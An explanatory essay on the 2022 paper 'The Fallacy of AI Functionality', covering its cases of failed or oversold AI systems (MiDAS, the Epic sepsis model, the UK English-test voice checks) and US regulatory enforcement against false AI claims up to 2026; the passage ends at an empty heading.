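# "The Fallacy of AI Functionality": the 2022 argument that many deployed AI systems do not work

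## The assumption that AI systems work, up to 2022

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to decide which people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. MiDAS accused tens of thousands of people, many of them falsely. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), a paper on AI ethics and policy by Raji, Kumar and colleagues, uses MiDAS as its first example. It argues that many AI systems in use do not do the job people bought them for, and that those who write about the dangers of AI, critics as well as promoters, often assume that the systems work.

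Michigan confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings made up to August 2015 were false, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The error rate was 93% where no person had reviewed the computer's finding. Some of the triggers were crude. Years later, a claimant who had made a mistake in filing could still be accused of fraud for picking "I needed the money" from a multiple-choice menu, Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) reported.

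Brian Russell, a maintenance electrician with two children, first learned that the system had accused him when officials seized his tax refund of nearly $11,000 in 2016, according to a Detroit Free Press story reposted online in 2021. He filed for bankruptcy as a result, and the state cleared him in 2018.

Claimants had brought a class action in 2015. In July 2022, a month after the paper appeared, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could sue the state for damages, and in October the state agreed to pay $20 million (*Michigan to settle UIA false fraud case for $20M*, 2022). A judge gave final approval in January 2024. The money went to about 3,000 people, who were to get back more than the agency had wrongly claimed from them (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). The agency had first estimated that more than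 40,000 people were affected (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024).

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" criticizes what it calls the functionality assumption, the unstated belief, in debates about a system's ethics or risks, that the system does what its makers claim. An audit of MiDAS, for example, could have found that it accused men and women at the same rate without revealing that 93% of its unreviewed accusations were wrong. The paper was written by two computer scientists, Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, and I. Elizabeth Kumar of Brown University, with Aaron Horowitz of the American Civil Liberties Union and Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. They published it at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, held in Seoul in June 2022.

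### What it means for a system to work

Raji and colleagues consider three definitions of functionality and find each of them wanting. A dictionary would have it that a functional product is fit for its intended use. Their objection is that some intended uses are impossible. Software meant to read criminality from a face has an intended use, and no version of it could ever be fit for that use. (One could reply that the definition copes well enough, since such software is simply unfit. What it leaves out is that the fault lies in the task, so that no repair to the product will help.)

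Buyers can check a product against its vendor's claims, which seems to make those claims a more practical standard. But the vendor chooses the specification, and a product can meet all of it without solving the buyer's problem. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, described another weakness in an interview for *Fake AI*, a 2021 collection edited by Frederike Kaltheuner: whoever tests a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, can get almost any accuracy by choosing easier or harder cases.

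The remaining option is to define functionality by the expectations of stakeholders, meaning everyone with an interest in the system. Those expectations include privacy and fair treatment, so this definition would turn every ethical complaint into a complaint that the product is broken. The authors settle for classifying the ways in which systems fail.

The missing definition of functionality matters more than "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" allows. The paper says that a product that does not work calls for no weighing of pros and cons, only "a much simpler calculation": it should not be on the market. It also grants that stakeholders have different notions of accuracy. MiDAS clearly did not work, but judging a tool that is right four times in five still requires weighing pros and cons, because the answer depends on how much harm its mistakes do and how well people did the job before.

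### Criti-hype and snake oil

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, had already criticized what he called "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. He used the term for criticism that accepts the industry's account of what a product can do but presents it as a threat instead of a promise. According to Horning's *The postman always rings twice*, Vinsel's example was the alarm over manipulation on social media, which repeated the industry's doubtful claims about how well its advertising worked.

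Raji and colleagues add the example of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that said it could use Facebook data to target voters by personality. Many commentators treated it as able to swing elections. The paper quotes press reporting from 2018 that found its product "barely better than chance" at giving individuals the right personality scores. The example supports Vinsel's point about influence, but it also shows a limit to that point, because the firm had obtained the data of millions of people without their consent, which was wrong whether or not the product worked.

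In a 2019 talk that spread widely online, Narayanan criticized companies that sell AI, calling much of what they market under that name "snake oil", after the quack remedies of nineteenth-century America. He used the term to mean a commercial product with no evidence that it works and strong scientific reasons to think it could not work. He spoke out because companies were using hiring software in which AI supposedly judged applicants' suitability from the way they talked in video interviews.

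Narayanan argued more broadly that predicting what will happen to a person is a different kind of task from those on which AI had made real progress. As evidence, he cited the Fragile Families Challenge, in which hundreds of participants applied machine learning to a rich dataset about children in difficult circumstances to predict outcomes in their lives six years later. According to Narayanan, no team did significantly better than chance on any outcome.

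Narayanan said employers buy such tools because existing hiring practice is so poor that even "an elaborate random-number generator", which he suspected some of the products were, would improve on it. The employer gets a ranking of a thousand applicants at low cost and has little reason to check whether the ranking means anything. VentureBeat reported that Narayanan went on to write a newsletter and a book on the theme with Sayash Kapoor, then his doctoral student. Raji also had an essay in *Fake AI*, on the carelessness of engineers, and the 2022 paper extends this line of criticism from the companies to the people who set out to restrain them.

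### Where the assumption enters

Raji and colleagues look for the assumption that AI systems work in each of the main themes of AI policy. On trust, they rely on a review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, of ethics guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies. They report that Jobin and colleagues found few guidelines acknowledging that AI might not work as advertised, and just one "of the hundreds reviewed" that put fulfilling public expectations ahead of making systems understandable.

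The review is weak evidence for this. It covers 84 documents, of which 28 mention trust, and it reports no finding about whether guidelines consider that AI may fail to work. But it describes some guidelines that propose reliability as a basis for trust, others that call for monitoring systems over time, and one that warns against trusting AI too much. The phrase about AI fulfilling its "world changing potential", which Raji and colleagues quote as typical of the genre, comes from a single IBM document. Jobin and colleagues also found that what the guidelines say about harm mostly concerns discrimination, breaches of privacy and bodily injury, rather than malicious use, which Raji and colleagues say dominates.

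The charge is still partly right. The review sorts the guidelines' contents into eleven principles, and none of them is that a system should do its job properly. The most common are transparency (73 documents) and justice and fairness (68). Reliability appears only as a means to other ends.

The paper's claim about the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also needs correcting. Raji and colleagues write that the OECD's AI principles make no explicit mention of basic functionality, but Principle 1.4, *Robustness, security and safety*, already said before the paper appeared that AI systems should "function appropriately" in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions. The principle sets no standard of performance, though, so it is still fair to say that the OECD gives functionality too little emphasis. Raji and colleagues make a stronger point about the US National Institute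 of Standards and Technology, which in their reading defines trustworthiness largely by how willing people are to use a system. That definition makes trust the public's duty without requiring institutions to earn it.

People who campaign to "democratise" AI, by giving more people the data and tools to build it, also assume that it works. Wider access is a benefit only if what people build is useful. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments and researchers pressed for looser control of data sharing so that more people could develop medical AI, while others raised concerns about privacy, security and discrimination. Raji and colleagues write that for some time nobody tested whether the tools helped, and that later reviews found them unsuitable for clinical use.

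Warnings about misuse start from a system that works too well. Before 2022 much of the concern about large language models, programs trained on huge quantities of text to produce more of it, was that propagandists would use them to generate convincing falsehoods. The authors call such threats credible but say that attention to them displaced duller hazards, such as a company releasing a model that gives wrong answers. (They extend the charge to fears of losing control of AI altogether.)

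The strongest example of this assumption in "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" is research on fairness. Researchers commonly start with the most accurate model and ask how much accuracy they must give up to treat groups more equally. "Accurate" here means in agreement with the recorded data. If a company wants to know who works well but its records show who was promoted, a model can match the records closely and still fail to identify good workers. This is a failure of construct validity, meaning that what the model predicts does not represent what its users care about. In such cases, there may be no useful accuracy to give up. One of the paper's examples is a 2015 method by Michael Feldman and colleagues for removing a model's unequal effects on different groups while preserving the order in which it ranks people, an approach that makes sense only if the order was right.

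Audits of hiring software have the same gap. According to Raji and colleagues, auditors focus on the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that the selection rate for a protected group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If a tool passes 50 of every 100 men, it should pass at least 40 of every 100 women. Auditors rarely mention whether anyone has validated the tool's predictions. A program that chose applicants at random would pass such an audit, given enough applicants, because it would select from each group at about the same rate.

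In the paper's account, only some uses of explanation assume that the model works. Engineers want to see inside a model to debug it, so they are concerned with whether it works. A person who demands an explanation to contest a decision can also contest its accuracy. But explanation meant as advice does assume a working model, because telling a rejected borrower what to change before applying again helps only if the model tracks something real.

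"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" also notes exceptions to this assumption. The chief one is the US Food and Drug Administration, whose guidance on AI in medical software emphasizes performance and does not take it for granted. The European Union's draft AI Act also included performance requirements. The paper later notes that AI failures are most visible in healthcare, partly because medicine already had rigorous ways of evaluating products. This should worry people in other fields, where a lack of known failures may mean only that nobody has looked.

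### Believing and granting

A writer who does not discuss whether a system works may believe that it does, or may be granting the point for the sake of argument. Someone who opposes face recognition at protests can say that it would be wrong even if it never made a mistake. There is good reason to argue this way, because an objection based on errors no longer applies once the vendor fixes them. Narayanan himself does this. He separates the critique of accuracy from the critiques of bias and of questionable applications, and says accuracy is not always the most relevant of them. He would ask why anyone should build software that guesses a taxi passenger's gender to choose advertisements.

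The texts that Raji and colleagues cite show less belief that AI works than the word "fallacy" suggests. IBM's sentence about world-changing potential does express that belief. A 2016 law article by Solon Barocas and Selbst, who also co-wrote the 2022 paper, expresses it more cautiously, holding that in many cases one can assume a decision based on data mining to be at least statistically valid. Feldman's method is conditional, showing how to make a ranking's effects more equal if the ranking is sound. Warnings about propaganda from language models were largely forecasts about future models, which imply nothing about how well existing ones worked. The paper also doesn't count how many texts make the functionality assumption. Raji and colleagues reviewed reported AI failures systematically but chose their examples of the assumption by hand, and by the end of the discussion they make the weaker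 claim that policy often considers functionality but gives it less emphasis than other concerns.

Their evidence supports that weaker claim, which still matters in practice. In *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Vinsel advised managers to ask "What is the evidence?" before asking what a technology implies. A philosopher can skip that first question without harm because the argument is openly hypothetical. But an auditor of hiring software who skips it omits a check that applicants and employers might reasonably expect. The omission affects them the same way whether the auditor believed the product worked or never asked.

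## How the 2022 paper sorts failures

Raji and colleagues collected cases of failure to show that the functionality assumption is wrong. They began with the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incident and Controversy Repository, a spreadsheet of over 800 cases that journalism professionals had compiled together. They kept a case if someone had described the technology as AI, machine learning or data-driven and the reported harm came from its failure. That left 283 cases from 2012 to 2021.

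The authors divided the 283 cases among themselves and tagged each one with the part that had failed or the cause of the failure. Between rounds of tagging, they met to revise, merge and group the tags, ending with ten types of failure in four families. They looked for faults in the product and set aside failures of the institutions around it. They then picked well-known cases from the press and academic literature to illustrate each type, so the examples in the paper are not a sample of the 283.

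| Family | Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | The data have no plausible link to what the system is meant to predict | Inferring criminality from faces |
| | Practically impossible | The necessary data do not exist or are out of reach | Predictive policing |
| Engineering failures | Design | Developers choose the wrong inputs, targets or balance of errors | Voice checks on UK English tests |
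| | Implementation | Developers carry out a reasonable plan badly or test it too little | Idaho's Medicaid formula; the Epic sepsis model |
| | Missing safety features | Nothing stops a foreseeable error from doing harm | A Nest smoke alarm that a stray wave of the hand could silence |
| Post-deployment failures | Robustness | Conditions in use differ from those in development | Google's answer about seizures |
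| | Adversarial attacks | Someone sets out to fool the system | 3D-printed masks that defeat face recognition |
| | Unanticipated interactions | Users do something the designers did not plan for | Police searches with unsuitable photographs |
| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities | A seller makes a provably untrue claim | ScaleFactor's "AI" bookkeeping, which accountants mostly did by hand |
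| | Misrepresented capabilities | A seller markets a product for a job it cannot reliably do | Amazon Rekognition; IBM Watson |

### Impossible tasks

In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper in which they claimed to infer criminality from a picture of a face "with no racial bias". Raji and colleagues class this task as conceptually impossible. They cite an open letter from the Coalition for Critical Technology, which argued that only the bias in the category of "criminality" could connect a person's looks with a tendency to commit crime. Such a program has to learn from data such as arrests or convictions, which partly reflect whom the police stop and whom the courts believe. If it predicted convictions from photographs better than chance, it might have learned only those habits of the police and courts, so a higher accuracy score would not answer the objection.

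Predictive policing tools forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. Raji and colleagues call the task practically impossible because accurate data on when and where crimes occur "does not and will never exist". Some victims are less likely than others to call the police. Officers also record more offenses where they patrol more, and a model trained on their records will tend to send them back to the same streets. Some records date from periods of unlawful policing.

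A forecast could still be useful even though this argument rules out a perfect one. Victims report some offenses fairly reliably, such as car thefts they want to claim insurance for, and a forecast of those might be good enough to act on. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" argues from the state of the data and cites no trial in which a policing tool failed.

The word "impossible" is also too strong for half of the family, the practically impossible tasks. Raji and colleagues introduce the whole family as tasks at which no AI "can ever possibly work", but then say that a task may be practically impossible for some developers and not for others. Their healthcare examples are of this kind. American patient records are fragmented and full of errors because of how the country organizes and bills for care, and a health system with better records might not have the same problem. The claim about faces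 doesn't depend on the quality of records, so later events are much less likely to overturn it.

### Engineering failures

In 2011 Idaho tried to build a formula to limit how much assistance people with intellectual and developmental disabilities could receive through Medicaid, a US public health insurance program. Recipients reported sudden, drastic cuts. When the Idaho branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked how the state calculated the allowances, it learned that the method was a trade secret. The formula became public only after a class action and a court order. According to Richard Eppink, the branch's legal director, the developers had thrown out two-thirds of their historical records because of data-entry errors and figures that made no sense, and built the formula on the rest. Staff who reviewed appeals did not correct the formula's mistakes because they thought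 they lacked both the authority and the expertise to question the result.

Outside researchers have measured the failure of the Epic Sepsis Model in detail. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. University of Michigan researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, about two-thirds of the total. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

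Researchers often summarize such a model's accuracy with the area under the curve, the chance that it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The Michigan researchers found 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from outside tests of the model have ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

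The Michigan researchers and Epic disagreed partly over what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and not very meaningful to patients or hospitals (the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

Raji and colleagues seem to have misread one of the Michigan findings. They write that the model "discriminated against under-represented demographics". The study's summary reports poor "discrimination", a statistical term for how well a model separates patients who develop a condition from those who don't. The summary does not compare demographic groups.

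Epic released a second version in November 2022. Its developers trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and on each hospital's own patients, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. With the alert level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients whom the new version flagged had sepsis, against 7% to 14% for the old one. They saw no sign that it worked disproportionately worse for any age, sex, racial or ethnic group. (The comparison favors the new version somewhat, because the researchers judged both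 by the definition on which Epic had trained it.)

So Epic could fix much of this failure, as one would expect of an engineering fault, but the new version has been slow to reach patients. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organizations were using it and more than 100 were still using the original.

### The English-test accusations

In February 2014 a BBC program showed stand-ins taking the spoken English tests that many applicants needed for UK visas. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, turned to Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organization behind the test. ETS ran its recordings through voice-recognition software, which it had never used on this test, to find the same voice in different candidates' tests. Two people then listened to each match.

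ETS classed 33,663 of 58,458 UK tests (58%) as invalid, meaning it saw clear evidence of cheating, and another 39% as questionable, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019). The Home Office began revoking the visas of people with invalid results, and for two years it did so without an expert's opinion on the voice evidence.

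Raji and colleagues treat this as a design failure, because the system gave more weight to catching cheats than to protecting honest candidates. It may have favored sensitivity (the share of cheats it caught) over specificity (the share of honest candidates it cleared), though they say they can't be sure its developers trained it that way.

They also report that experts' estimates of the error rate ran from 1% to 30%, but don't say what the rate measures. If it is the share of invalid results that were wrong, ETS falsely accused about 340 people at the low end and about 10,100 at the high end.

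That assumption doesn't hold for the high end. The 30% comes from an expert whom the National Union of Students hired, and it was his upper estimate for the human listeners alone. He thought the software might be wrong about 1% to 20% of recordings. To accuse an honest candidate, the software had to make a mistake and the listeners had to miss it. Multiplying 20% by 30% gives 6%, or about 2,020 people, which matches the expert's own estimate of up to 2,000. (The multiplication assumes that the two kinds of error are unrelated. A recording too poor for the software may also be too poor for a listener, and he found that half of the few recordings he heard fell below the minimum quality for voice analysis.)

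The low figure also has problems. The Home Office's own expert reached it by starting with a 2% error rate from a pilot on a different ETS test and arguing that human checks would bring that rate well below 1%. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used, and neither heard many recordings. ETS had run no pilot or control group for this test. Even a reliable error rate would not be enough to work out the share of accusations that were false, since that also depends on how many candidates cheated. If nearly everyone had cheated, even careless checks would have led to few false accusations.

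The courts' view has been closer to the Home Office's. In March 2022, three months before "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" appeared, the Upper Tribunal held in *DK and RK* (2022) that the evidence was "amply sufficient" to prove cheating unless the accused person had a credible answer to it. The tribunal saw no proper basis for a false positive rate above 3%, which on the same assumption would mean about 1,010 people. It relied partly on criminal convictions and other evidence of widespread fraud. But it also reasoned that ETS, which ran well-regarded tests internationally, could not have kept that work if people thought its administration unreliable. This reasoning is close to the functionality assumption because it treats a supplier's reputation as evidence that its system works.

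The effects were serious even if the low estimates are right. By March 2019, the UK had forcibly removed around 2,500 people whose names the Home Office had matched to invalid or questionable tests, though not always because of the test. Raji and colleagues write that only 3,600 of 12,500 people who appealed won. That understates how well the appeals did, because many had no recorded winner. Among those where the National Audit Office could identify a winner, the individual won about 40%. The Home Office analyzed only the first 385 cases it lost. The person proved their innocence in 17% of them, and the tribunal found cheating unproven in 57%.

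The dispute was still going on twelve years after the broadcast. In *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office* (2026), three men sought damages in the High Court, and the Home Office again alleged in its defence that they had cheated. The judge barred it from repeating the allegation against two of them, who had already won their appeals, but allowed it against the third, whose appeal had never been decided.

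The case supports the paper's complaint about missing safeguards much better than it supports a claim that the software didn't work. The best-documented fault lies with the Home Office, which acted on the results before anyone independent had checked them. Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, criticized it for not protecting innocent people as vigorously as it pursued cheats. The paper's classification was meant to exclude institutional failures like this one.

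### Failures in use

The news site Motherboard reported that the Las Vegas police used pictures labeled "non-suitable" in records for almost half of their face-recognition searches in one year. Poor pictures make the software much more likely to identify the wrong person. Other departments have uploaded sketches and celebrity photographs.

Raji and colleagues argue that designers can foresee such misuse and prevent some of it with instructions, warnings or an error message. This is a fair reply to someone who blames the police rather than the software, if the software accepts a sketch without warning the user. It would be less fair if an officer had clicked past a clear warning.

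"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" takes its examples of poor robustness largely from language models. When someone asked Google's search engine what to do during a seizure, a language model took its answer from a list of what *not* to do. The paper also cites models that could be confused by misspellings or small changes of format. These models date from 2021 or earlier. By late 2026 the leading models routinely handled ordinary misspellings and negation, so the examples are out of date.

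Robustness remains a problem in other products. The new Epic model works noticeably better in some hospitals than in others. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system in the study by Wong and colleagues had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, and another at 37. A hospital that copied its neighbor's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

### Claims about what a product can do

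In 2018 the ACLU of Northern California used Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service, to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 of them, a disproportionate share of whom were people of color. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold, the minimum score for reporting a match, and said that police should set it at 95% or 99%.

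Raji and colleagues answer that Amazon's blog posts and other marketing had used 80% or 85%, as the ACLU had. The advice to go higher was in manuals that users did not read, and at least one police client said it had not known that it needed to change the default. The test therefore shows that Amazon sold the product to police without making clear how they had to use it. It doesn't show how Rekognition performs at 99%. (The ACLU, which produced this evidence and much of the evidence on Idaho, employs Horowitz, one of the paper's authors.)

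IBM promoted Watson, its AI system, as an answer to many of healthcare's problems. One version, trained on invented patients instead of real ones, gave "unsafe and incorrect" advice on cancer treatment. In another project, with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, Watson was supposed to extract information from leukemia patients' records. It did poorly on time-dependent details, such as the order of treatments, which doctors' notes often leave confused. MD Anderson cancelled the project after spending $62 million. Raji and colleagues mistakenly place the cancellation at "Memorial-Sloan Kettering", a different cancer center, in New York, although an earlier passage of their paper correctly places the leukemia project at MD Anderson.

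### Overlaps and missing counts

Many of these cases fit more than one type. The paper lists Watson as both an impossible task and a communication failure. Idaho's formula counts as both a bad implementation and a system without a safety feature, which are both types of engineering failure. Raji and colleagues classify the Epic model as an implementation failure because its makers had tested it too little, but a model that learns to predict billing codes could equally be a design failure.

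Overlap does little harm if the aim is to list everything that can go wrong, or to match each fault to a remedy, but it would matter to anyone counting how many failures are of each kind. Banerjee and Chanda (2020), in *AI Failures*, instead sort failures into five causes, including poor hardware and the inability to make moral judgments. They treat the Rekognition test as a design error, guessing that the software relied on facial features that vary mainly among white people. Raji and colleagues attribute the same result to salesmanship. Both could be right, since the design would explain why the errors fell unevenly, and the salesmanship would explain why the police might not have expected them.

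The paper doesn't give the number of cases for any of its ten types, so readers can't tell whether impossible tasks made up half of the 283 cases or only a few. It also doesn't report how often two people separately tagging the same case chose the same type. The researchers divided the cases among themselves, so they may not have had enough cases tagged by two people to calculate this.

Some of the systems also involve little or no machine learning. ScaleFactor's customers were mostly paying for human bookkeepers, and the first Epic model used a form of logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that not all the benefit systems they discuss, which include Michigan's MiDAS, rely on machine learning. Including such products makes sense in a paper about what companies and governments sell or adopt as AI, but not all the failures are evidence about the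 more advanced techniques also called AI.

The paper's most important limit is that its cases can't show how often AI products fail. It opens with the claim that AI systems in use "often do not work", but all 283 cases are there because something went wrong. A repository of incidents and controversies would not have included products that worked without incident, or failures that nobody noticed. The cases do show that AI products can fail in many ways, some of them basic, and that the harm can be severe.

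Finding that out would require listing products before knowing which of them work, and then testing them all. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* comes closer for a single company. It pooled outside tests of five Epic prediction tools, including the sepsis model, and found that their accuracy was lower than Epic had reported and varied widely. It covers only the tools that outside researchers had chosen to test, so it isn't a full count either.

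## Legal and organisational remedies, 2022 to 2026

Raji and colleagues argue that lawyers and regulators have more legal options when they treat an AI system as a broken product. Concerns about discrimination and due process often raise hard legal questions and prompt proposals for reform, but most countries already have laws about products that don't do what the seller promised. "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find," they write. Events since 2022 mostly support their argument where a seller made a false claim. Outcomes have been less encouraging for people harmed by a system that somebody else bought.

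### The Federal Trade Commission's powers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A company acts deceptively if it makes a misleading claim that matters to customers. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone believed the claim. The claim can be implicit, as when a product's design suggests an ability that the product lacks. Raji and colleagues think this power is especially well suited to software sold for impossible tasks, since anyone who sells such software has to imply that it can work.

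The FTC can find a practice unfair regardless of what the seller said. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. This could protect a shopper whom a store's camera system wrongly identifies as a thief, even though the shopper never saw an advertisement for the system. Raji and colleagues compare such cases to data security, where the FTC has sued companies for leaving customers' data open to hackers. By analogy, a company could be responsible for a foreseeable AI failure even if an outsider helped to cause it. They admit that the FTC's power over unfairness is more controversial than its power over deception.

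The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek an injunction, or negotiate a consent order and fine the company if it later breaks that order. Because the FTC polices businesses, it could at most have pursued the companies that sold MiDAS to Michigan, not the state agency that relied on it.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission can ban or recall products that physically injure people, and other federal agencies oversee cars and consumer finance. State attorneys general enforce their states' own laws against deceptive practices. A California law also lets individuals seek a court order to stop business conduct that breaks other laws, even where those laws give them no right to sue.

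### Enforcement since 2022

The case closest to what Raji and colleagues had in mind was the FTC's December 2023 settlement with Rite Aid. The drugstore chain had used face recognition in hundreds of stores between about 2012 and 2020 to look for people on a watchlist. The FTC described the program as "inadequately tested and operationally deficient" and said Rite Aid had not considered what would happen to people whom the software wrongly matched. The settlement banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The victims had bought nothing from the software's makers, and the FTC acted against the company that used the system.

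In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases together as Operation AI Comply. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024) lists the targets as DoNotPay, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, FBA Machine and Rytr. Three were business-opportunity schemes, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. Another firm, Arnold & Porter, wrote in *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024) that four of the cases fitted squarely within the agency's tradition, which supports the claim that authority was easy to find. But a false promise of easy income is much the same fraud with or without AI, so the three schemes reveal little about how regulators handle software that performs badly.

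DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had neither tested whether the chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer nor hired lawyers to check its legal output. The final order, which the commissioners approved 5–0 in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. Asking a seller for the evidence behind its advertising is useful against AI products because the regulator doesn't have to measure how bad the product is.

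Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but in its case against the company, the FTC said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. If half the texts in such a test came from AI, guessing would score 50%. According to the complaint, Workado had trained or adjusted its model only for academic writing, while telling customers that it had also used blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

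The FTC's final order forbids Workado to advertise its detectors' accuracy without competent and reliable evidence, but it doesn't require the company to withdraw a tool that performs badly. DoNotPay may also keep selling its service, as long as it has proof for any comparison to a real lawyer. Raji and colleagues had written that a product that doesn't work should not be on the market, but deception law regulates only what the seller says about the product, so a company can comply by promising less.

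### The Rytr reversal

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could, among other things, produce detailed customer reviews from little input. Some subscribers generated hundreds or thousands of them. In a 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive the public and that the service was unfair. Rytr settled by agreeing not to offer any service for generating reviews.

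On December 22, 2025, the FTC, under new leadership and with Rytr's consent, canceled that settlement. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the agency was to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC found that the complaint hadn't alleged that anyone published a false review, or that Rytr knew of customers using reviews to break the law. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit. The FTC argued that the original theory would also make pencil and typewriter manufacturers liable.

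This reversal mostly doesn't bear on the 2022 thesis, because the FTC had objected to Rytr's tool for what it did well. It wrote convincing reviews, and the agency feared that people would misuse them. The order itself separates this from false claims about what AI can do, citing DoNotPay as a case the agency had been right to bring. The FTC promised in its announcement to keep pursuing such claims. (There was a question of performance in the complaint, which said that Rytr generated reviews without regard for accuracy. A tool that invents details fails an honest customer as well as helping a dishonest one.)

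The order could still make it harder to bring unfairness cases over AI that does not work. It faults the original complaint for offering no empirical or qualitative evidence that the harm outweighed the benefits, and it counts the availability of new tools as a benefit in itself. Anyone who claimed that a poorly performing hiring tool was unfair would need the same kind of evidence that its harm outweighed its benefits, including its availability.

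### Active Listening

The FTC's 2026 case against Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, concerned a service called "Active Listening" that they sold to small businesses. The firms claimed it used AI to pick up conversations near phones and other smart devices and aim local advertisements at the speakers. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data. It said the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup and didn't accurately place advertisements in the areas customers had chosen.

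Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each, to compensate Cox's customers. The FTC announced on August 27, 2026 that it had made the orders final. They last 20 years, according to *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) on the marketing news site PPC Land, and each violation could cost up to $53,088.

A critic who believed the firms' sales pitch would have warned of mass eavesdropping that wasn't happening, a mistake Vinsel called criti-hype. The FTC objected to both the false claim and the idea itself. It said the service would have been illegal even if it had worked, because accepting an app's compulsory terms is not consent to having a company listen inside one's home.

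### A regulator's own assumption

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It targets companies that steer a system's answers toward undisclosed goals, especially what the FTC calls ideological ones. Earlier AI cases had largely concerned false claims about capability, as the law blog Inside Privacy noted in *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). In the new proposal, the FTC argues that AI companies have led users to expect a system that tries to be accurate, so secretly giving it another aim deceives them. A company could avoid deceiving users by disclosing the aim prominently.

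The proposal treats hallucinations, false statements that language models present as fact, differently. The FTC does not think they raise Section 5 issues "in and of themselves", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), though a company that misstated how often they occur could be acting deceptively. So a chatbot could often be wrong and still be lawful if its maker were candid about it. Raji and colleagues had hoped the law would cover poor performance itself, but the proposal offers little support for that when the cause is a technical limit.

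The FTC also argues in its proposed statement that federal law may override state laws that push companies to alter their systems' output. Its main example is Colorado's AI law, which it says might make developers liable for discrimination that results from their customers' use of AI. The executive order behind the proposal refers to states requiring changes to "truthful outputs". The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group for low-income consumers, urged the FTC to abandon the statement, saying that it wrongly treats any attempt to correct bias as making a system less accurate.

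The FTC's argument against Colorado's anti-discrimination law works only where the original output was sound, so it relies on the functionality assumption. Raji and colleagues had made a similar objection to research on fairness. The proposal also faces the paper's problem of definition. In *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), Arnold & Porter expected companies to complain that the FTC had not clearly defined "accuracy" or "objectivity", terms that are hard to apply to a system with many uses.

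In October 2026 the agency also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents, CBS News reported.

### Products liability

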